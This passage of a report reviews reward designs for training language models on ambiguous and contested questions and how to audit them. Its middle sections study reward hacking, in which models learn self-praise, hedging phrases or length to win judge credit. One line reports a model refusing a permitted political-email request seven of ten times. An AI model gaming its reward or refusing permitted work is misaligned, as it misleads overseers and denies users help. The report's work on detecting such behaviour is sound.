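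They tested a small Qwen model on answering questions about a passage and translating requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. "All valid answers found" is the percentage of ambiguous questions for which the model gave every valid answer. Precision is the percentage of its answers that were valid when the question was clear.

| Method | Passages: all valid answers found | Passages: precision on clear questions | Databases: all valid answers found | Databases: precision on clear questions |
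|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 45.5 | 40.6 | 3.8 | 18.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 20.3 | 70.6 | 58.8 | 74.7 |
| Recall and precision reward | 61.0 | 40.7 | 74.1 | 74.7 |
| Same reward, without rebalancing the data | 15.5 | 82.1 | 9.2 | 81.7 |

On databases, the reward greatly improved both measures. The trained model also found all the valid answers far more often than GPT-5.4, a much larger model, which did so 16.0 per cent of the time at its highest effort setting. But GPT-5.4 was only given a prompt, while the small model had trained on the same kind of request. On a different set of databases, the small model's figure fell to 49.1 per cent, still well above the 9.1 per cent for fine-tuning.

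On passages, the penalty for needless answers raised precision on clear questions by only 0.1 points, and about six in ten of the model's answers to them were still not valid. The scoring may partly explain this. A program can run two database queries and check whether the results match, but for passages the reward counted shared words, so "Poland" scores zero against the reference answer "the early Polish state". Without rebalancing, precision doubled, but the model usually missed some of the valid answers to ambiguous questions.

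Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, offering too many plausible interpretations is better than silently committing to the wrong one. That is reasonable when a user can pick the query she meant, but less helpful when she asks when Russia mobilised and gets two dates.

For the question about 1914, the reward would depend on how many readings the developer lists. If she lists all three, B earns 1 because it presents all three, and A earns 1/3. If she lists only Germany, A earns 1 and B earns 1/3. The developer decides whether the question is interpretive when she writes the list, so the reward can't be used to find that out.

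### Rewarding coverage of perspectives

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* applies a similar idea to questions about values. Its training data come from ValuePrism, a collection of social situations, each with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. The researchers removed perspectives that made the same point in different words and added new ones where too few remained, which left 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each. They fine-tuned models on 16,000 example responses written by a larger model, then used 12,000 situations for reinforcement learning.

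Each response lists perspectives in one sentence each, then gives a summary for the user. The scorer calculates coverage from the list. A response can earn up to 1.5 for coverage, 0.3 for avoiding repetition and 0.2 for following the format.

Matching the sentences to the reference perspectives is the hard part, because a scorer that matches every sentence to its closest reference may credit one perspective several times. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a model to measure how similar two sentences are. The scorer counts a pair only if each sentence is the other's best match and their similarity is at least 0.70, then removes both sentences and looks for the next pair. In an essay on 1914, this would stop a vague sentence about Berlin's support for Vienna from earning credit for both the Germany reading and the joint one.

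In a small test with paraphrased perspectives, the method matched every sentence correctly in 94 per cent of cases. Matching a model's own sentences is harder, because they may make a point that falls between two references. A small model trained with one-to-one matching scored 54.6 on situations with five perspectives, compared with 39.4 when trained without it.

The coverage reward rises in steps. Covering three of five perspectives earns 1.2, and covering four earns the full 1.5, so the model loses nothing by leaving out the fifth. If one perspective is harder to express or was rarer in the model's earlier training, the model may omit that one.

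For the three readings of 1914, this reward would give Answer A 1.1 and Answers B and C 2.0 each, assuming full marks for format and no repetition. B and C therefore tie, as they do under plain coverage.

The researchers compared trained and prompted models on OvertonBench, which uses viewpoints from a survey, and on their own test, in which a model estimates whether a response implies each reference perspective.

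| Model | Researchers' own test | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training helped Qwen on both tests, but Qwen beat GPT-5.4 only on the researchers' own test. That test's reference perspectives come from the same collection as the training data and follow the same sentence template that Qwen learned to use. Its scorer, much like the model that supplied the reward, is a model that compares the meanings of sentences. Some of Qwen's lead may therefore come from learning wording that such models score highly.

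The researchers repeated their test with two other scoring models and still found that training smaller models helped. The result is therefore less likely to come from an error specific to one scorer, but all the scorers used the same references. OvertonBench is a better check because its questions and viewpoints come from elsewhere. But an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimated how well each response represented people's views, so those people still need to confirm the improvement.

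### Turning criteria into one number

Coverage, accuracy and reasoning are separate qualities, but reinforcement learning usually requires a single score. The algorithms in most of these experiments generate several responses to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. The way a developer combines the criteria therefore determines which responses the model learns from.

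The usual method is a weighted sum, as in the ten-point rubric for 1914. It is easy to understand, but very different answers can tie. Suppose one answer loses three points for never comparing the readings but gets everything else right. Another compares them well but loses three points for basing its argument on a false date and discussing none of the required evidence. Both get 7, so the reward does not favor the accurate one.

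A minimum threshold prevents good reasoning from making up for false facts:

reward = 0 if the argument depends on a factual error, otherwise the weighted sum

Puri and colleagues use such a threshold when they withhold all reward for repeated answers. For 1914, a developer could set the threshold for facts, then average an answer's coverage with its mark for weighing the readings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. B would earn 1, C 0.50 and A 0.17. C could earn more only by weighing the readings, which is what a developer would want the model to learn.

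Thresholds have drawbacks too. If every response in a group fails, they all get zero, so the rewards don't show which came closest. A mistake by the fact-checker also does more damage. A fact-checker who relied on the French Yellow Book for the order of the mobilisations could reduce the reward for a correct answer to zero, whereas a weighted sum would deduct at most two points. The threshold should therefore apply only to facts that the developer has checked carefully and that the argument needs.

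Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted sum with a method from educational testing. An *item response model* treats each criterion like an exam question and uses the pattern of passes and failures to estimate the quality of the response:

P(pass criterion j) = Φ(aⱼ × (z − bⱼ))

Here z is the response's quality, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty, and aⱼ is its *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function, which turns any number into a probability. The reward is the value of z that best fits the verdicts, given a starting assumption that most responses are near average. A separate network, updated during training, predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its wording.

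Suppose a rubric has only two criteria, both with a discrimination of 1. The easy one, correct facts, has a difficulty of 0, and the hard one, comparing the readings, has a difficulty of 2. With a standard normal starting assumption, an answer that passes only the easy criterion gets a reward of about 0.43, and one that passes only the hard criterion gets about 0.62. This breaks the tie between the two answers, but in favour of the one with false facts, so a developer who uses this method for history would still need a factual threshold.

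Yazdani and colleagues trained models on medical, scientific and general rubrics, with GPT-5.5 judging each criterion. With Qwen3.5-4B, the new reward raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over a weighted sum. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points, and each result comes from a single training run. The clearer benefit was that training needed less judging. When the researchers judged only the most informative half of the criteria for each group of responses, the result was within 0.1 points of the weighted sum with full judging.

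The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, so a better response is more likely to pass every one of them. That may be roughly true of a medical answer, where knowledge helps with every criterion. In an essay on 1914, firm commitment can conflict with fair treatment of rivals, and a single scale can't represent the difference between A, which follows one, and C, which follows the other. A criterion about McMeekin's reading might also be largely unrelated to the rest of the rubric, in which case the model would give it low discrimination and little influence, even if historians thought it important. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that rubrics with such trade-offs may need several measures of quality.

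### From short answers to long analyses

All these methods require someone to write down the valid answers, perspectives or criteria before training. That is easiest when answers are short. HotpotQA's answers are names and phrases that a program can compare with a key, the medical answers are names of diseases, and the perspectives on values are single sentences. Yazdani and colleagues scored fuller responses, but their rubrics don't test whether a model can weigh several historical readings fairly. None of the experiments shows that a reward for listing answers also improves a long argument about which answer is best supported.

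Long lists of interpretations are a problem even when each answer is short. Saparina and Lapata also tested their reward on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions with no accompanying passage. About 7 per cent of its questions have more than five interpretations, and one has 41. Their reward still beat prompting and fine-tuning, but it scored only 13.6 out of 100 on the ambiguous questions, partly because a small model often didn't know the facts. Similarly, a model that recognises every sense of "responsible" can still fail the question about 1914 if it doesn't know the events of that July.

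An incomplete list is also harder to fix after training than after an evaluation. If a developer leaves McMeekin's reading out of an evaluation's reference set and later decides it belongs, she can add it and score the old answers again. But a model that has learned to omit that reading would need more training.

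## Checking whether training improved the analysis or only the score

If a developer trains a model on the ten-point rubric for 1914, the model's marks will probably rise, but its essays may not improve. The judge may give credit for criteria that an essay doesn't meet, or the essay may meet every criterion and still be poor because the rubric leaves out something important. Both are forms of reward hacking. The developer has to find out which problem she has, because a better judge can fix undeserved credit, but an incomplete rubric needs new criteria.

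### Credit for criteria that were not met

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied it in others. A panel of three more capable models from different companies, which took no part in the training, graded the answers with the same rubrics.

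Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had just started earning credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three outside judges reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

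The weak judge's scores rose sharply while the outside judges' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, read unstated points into an answer, or accepted a passage that was merely on the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, split among the three groups in nearly the same proportions.

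Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The gap should shrink as the model learns what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking midway through training, around when the outside judges' scores peaked.

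*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term *vacuous credit* for credit given when the required content is missing altogether. In its example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it the credit.

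To measure how often this happens, they had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses that had earned credit. It made two versions of each response, removing only the content that the criterion required from one and only generic statements from the other.

| Judge | Still gave credit without the required content | Still gave credit without the generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
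| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Some of the remaining credit may have been deserved if GPT-5.5 left traces of the required content. But these judges often gave credit that the text no longer supported.

MetaRubric gives each response three scores per criterion: whether it satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether it supports its claims. Only the lowest score counts. MetaRubric also rewrites vague criteria and adjusts their weights during training. Accuracy on a set of medical research questions was 6 to 20 percentage points higher than with ordinary training, depending on the model. But other training algorithms came within 2 points of MetaRubric on each model without these rubric changes, and each result comes from a single run.

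### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with the strong judge did learn to meet more of the criteria. The three outside judges preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they compared overall quality without a rubric.

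| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 without a rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6 per cent was for being correct or free of some fault. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer should include, but they can't list every way it could mislead. During training, the model's answers met more of the criteria for containing something and slightly fewer of those for being correct or free of faults, while growing longer and including more false claims.

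Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, and they ran each training setup once. The judges that worked without a rubric were also AI models, which may have rated the outputs lower just because they were longer. A bias against length would not by itself explain the lower ratings for factual correctness, though.

A developer can look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model look for poor answers that a rubric would pass, then revise the rubric to catch them. Across nine test sets, the revised rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1 per cent of the time, 3.1 percentage points more than the best alternative.

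### Planting a known bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows an answer's true quality or all of the judge's biases, so it is hard to say when reward hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed in which they planted the bias themselves:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

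The bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions, using one of four biases at a time. They marked the start of hacking as the step at which the reward had clearly diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

| Rewarded feature | Instruction-following: hacking began | Health: hacking began |
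|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Did not appear | Step 68 |
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| A particular format | Step 301 | Did not appear |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The model exploited a feature sooner when early good answers already tended to contain it. It took longest to exploit self-praise, which was at first more common in poor answers. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible because training on the real task also reinforces anything that happens to accompany good answers.

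The damage did not always show up on other tests. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the bias towards self-praise. But on Arena-Hard, a general test that also uses an AI judge, a model that had learned self-praise from the instruction-following data scored 10.5, up from 10.3 before training.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect hacking from the training records alone. An AI agent that compared early answers with late ones detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three runs. A developer should therefore save answers from several stages of training, because comparing hundreds of essays can reveal a habit that looks harmless in any one of them.

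### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the reward harder to exploit by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All responses to a question are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion gets no reward when that criterion is left out.

GPT-4o-mini judged the models' answers during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored their answers to different questions in testing. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model. The late score is the average over training steps 400 to 600.

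| Share of criteria hidden | Medical: peak | Medical: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On the medical questions, hiding 60 per cent of the criteria gave a slightly lower score late in training than hiding none. Hiding similar criteria together worked better than hiding them one by one, because a near-duplicate still in use could keep rewarding the same trick.

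The most interesting result for interpretive work is on science criteria that ask for a comparison. When about half the rubric was hidden, the share of these criteria that the 8-billion-parameter model met rose from 41.9 to 55.9 per cent. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no such gain with half the rubric hidden, but it did with 30 per cent hidden.

The method can't add a criterion that the rubric never had. With a rubric as short as the one for 1914, an essay built on a false date would lose no points at any step where the facts criterion was hidden, so the developer should check facts every time and hide only the other criteria.

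### What a model could learn from the 1914 rubric

None of these experiments trained a model to weigh historical readings, so applying them to 1914 is an inference. If Answer C added the words "having weighed the evidence" but still compared nothing, a judge that reads unstated reasoning into an answer could award it all three points for weighting, raising its mark from 4 to 7. Essays that name several readings and use balanced-sounding language probably tend to be better than average, so if the planted-bias results carry over, a model might find this shortcut early.

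The rubric grades one essay at a time, so it could also miss a model that gives the leading reading 50 per cent, the next 30 and the last 20 on every question. A historian might find those figures reasonable in a single essay. The developer can catch this by comparing the model's probabilities across many questions. She can also ask the model to suppose that a newly found document proves Russia's leaders had decided on war before 23 July. If the model gives McMeekin's reading the same probability as before, its probabilities don't depend on the evidence.

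### Asking for both sides

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a related check on political questions. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair ask for help with the same topic from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, followed by Grok 4 (96), Claude Opus 4.1 (95), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94), GPT-5 (89) and Llama 4 Maverick (66). Llama 4 scored far lower than Grok 4 but acknowledged opposing views almost as often, in 31 per cent of its answers compared with 34, so mentioning the other side is different from treating both sides equally.

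OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses five questions on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for faults such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier models, and strongly worded liberal prompts affected objectivity most. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't get a perfect score.

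Anthropic later reported higher scores for Claude, with 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026. In October it reported 99 per cent for three newer models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, did not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for that result. Its own small test shows why each pair needs repeating. Over ten attempts, GPT-6 Luna refused to write the Republican version of an email to a neighbour seven times and the Democratic version once.

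A high score is weaker evidence of good analysis if the model was trained on prompts like those in the test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) used the categories and task types in Anthropic's dataset to generate 3,240 new pairs for training, then evaluated the model with Anthropic's method. Any gain could partly reflect familiarity with that kind of prompt.

Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee substance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded a sample of Anthropic's test, it sometimes passed pairs in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude failed those pairs. The two graders agreed on 92 per cent of pairs overall, so a high rate of agreement can hide a grader's failure to penalise answers that lack substance. Paired answers may also differ in tone, which *Reducing Political Manipulation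 with Consistency Training* (2026) scores separately from helpfulness.

A paired test also doesn't show what a model says when nobody asks for a side. A model could write equally forceful essays against Germany and against Russia on request, and still give Answer A to everyone who asks a neutral question. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every political question with left-leaning arguments alone, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most models' texts on Swedish issues usually fell near the political centre. That finding is about the positions the models took, and a centrist text can still treat one side unfairly.

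People's approval is another standard. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI responses on 20 contested issues. Liberals approved of the default responses from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama more than conservatives did. The two groups gave similar approval to responses with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The researchers deliberately chose questions about values. For the 1914 question, the same format would produce something close to Answer C.

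A model that is fair under one set of conditions may not be fair under another. *Clash of Languages* (2026) applied Anthropic's criteria and found that models' neutrality varies with the language of the prompt. In *Polistemics* (2026), models scored between 94 and 99 per cent across German parties under normal conditions, but the gaps between parties grew when information was missing or vague. The main causes were poor calibration and unfaithfulness to the sources, while partiality contributed little. An evaluator working on 1914 should therefore include questions on which the documents provide little evidence, such as what Bethmann Hollweg expected.

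### An audit in five steps

The developer needs the model from before training, the trained model and a set of questions that neither has trained on. She should mix the two models' answers and hide which model wrote each one.

1. Grade the answers with historians and AI judges that had no part in the training, after validating those judges on contested grades. Have some of them use the rubric and others judge overall quality without it. If outside graders using the rubric don't confirm the gain, the training judge is probably at fault. If they confirm it but graders without the rubric prefer the old answers, the rubric is probably missing something.
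2. Compare answers of equal length by asking both models for the same number of words. Cutting long answers short would remove their conclusions. Weighing several readings takes space, so the developer should report the full-length results too.
3. Remove stock hedging phrases, such as "historians disagree", and grade again. Leave the reasons and probabilities in place. The mark should barely change. Then do the reverse, removing the reasons and keeping the phrases, and check that the mark falls.
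4. Ask settled questions, such as whether Germany gave Austria-Hungary the blank cheque. Count how often each model shows false balance by treating a baseless answer as a serious rival.
5. Ask for the best case for each of two defensible readings, several times, and compare the quality of the evidence as well as the length and tone. Follow each pair with a neutral version of the question.

The invented results below show why a developer needs more than one of these checks.

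| Check | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's average mark | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Historians' average mark | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| Historians' average mark at equal length | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Training judge's average mark without hedging phrases | 4.9 | 6.4 |
| Settled questions answered with false balance | 2 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Pairs treated equally | 90 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

The training judge's average score rose by 3 points, but the historians' grades support only 1.2 points of that gain, and only 0.3 when the answers compared are of equal length. Stock phrases now raise the training judge's score by 1.6 points, up from 0.1. Results on the paired test improved, but false balance became six times as common, perhaps because the model had learned to present two sides of every question. This developer should correct the judge, add a penalty for false balance to the rubric and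 retrain from the earlier model.
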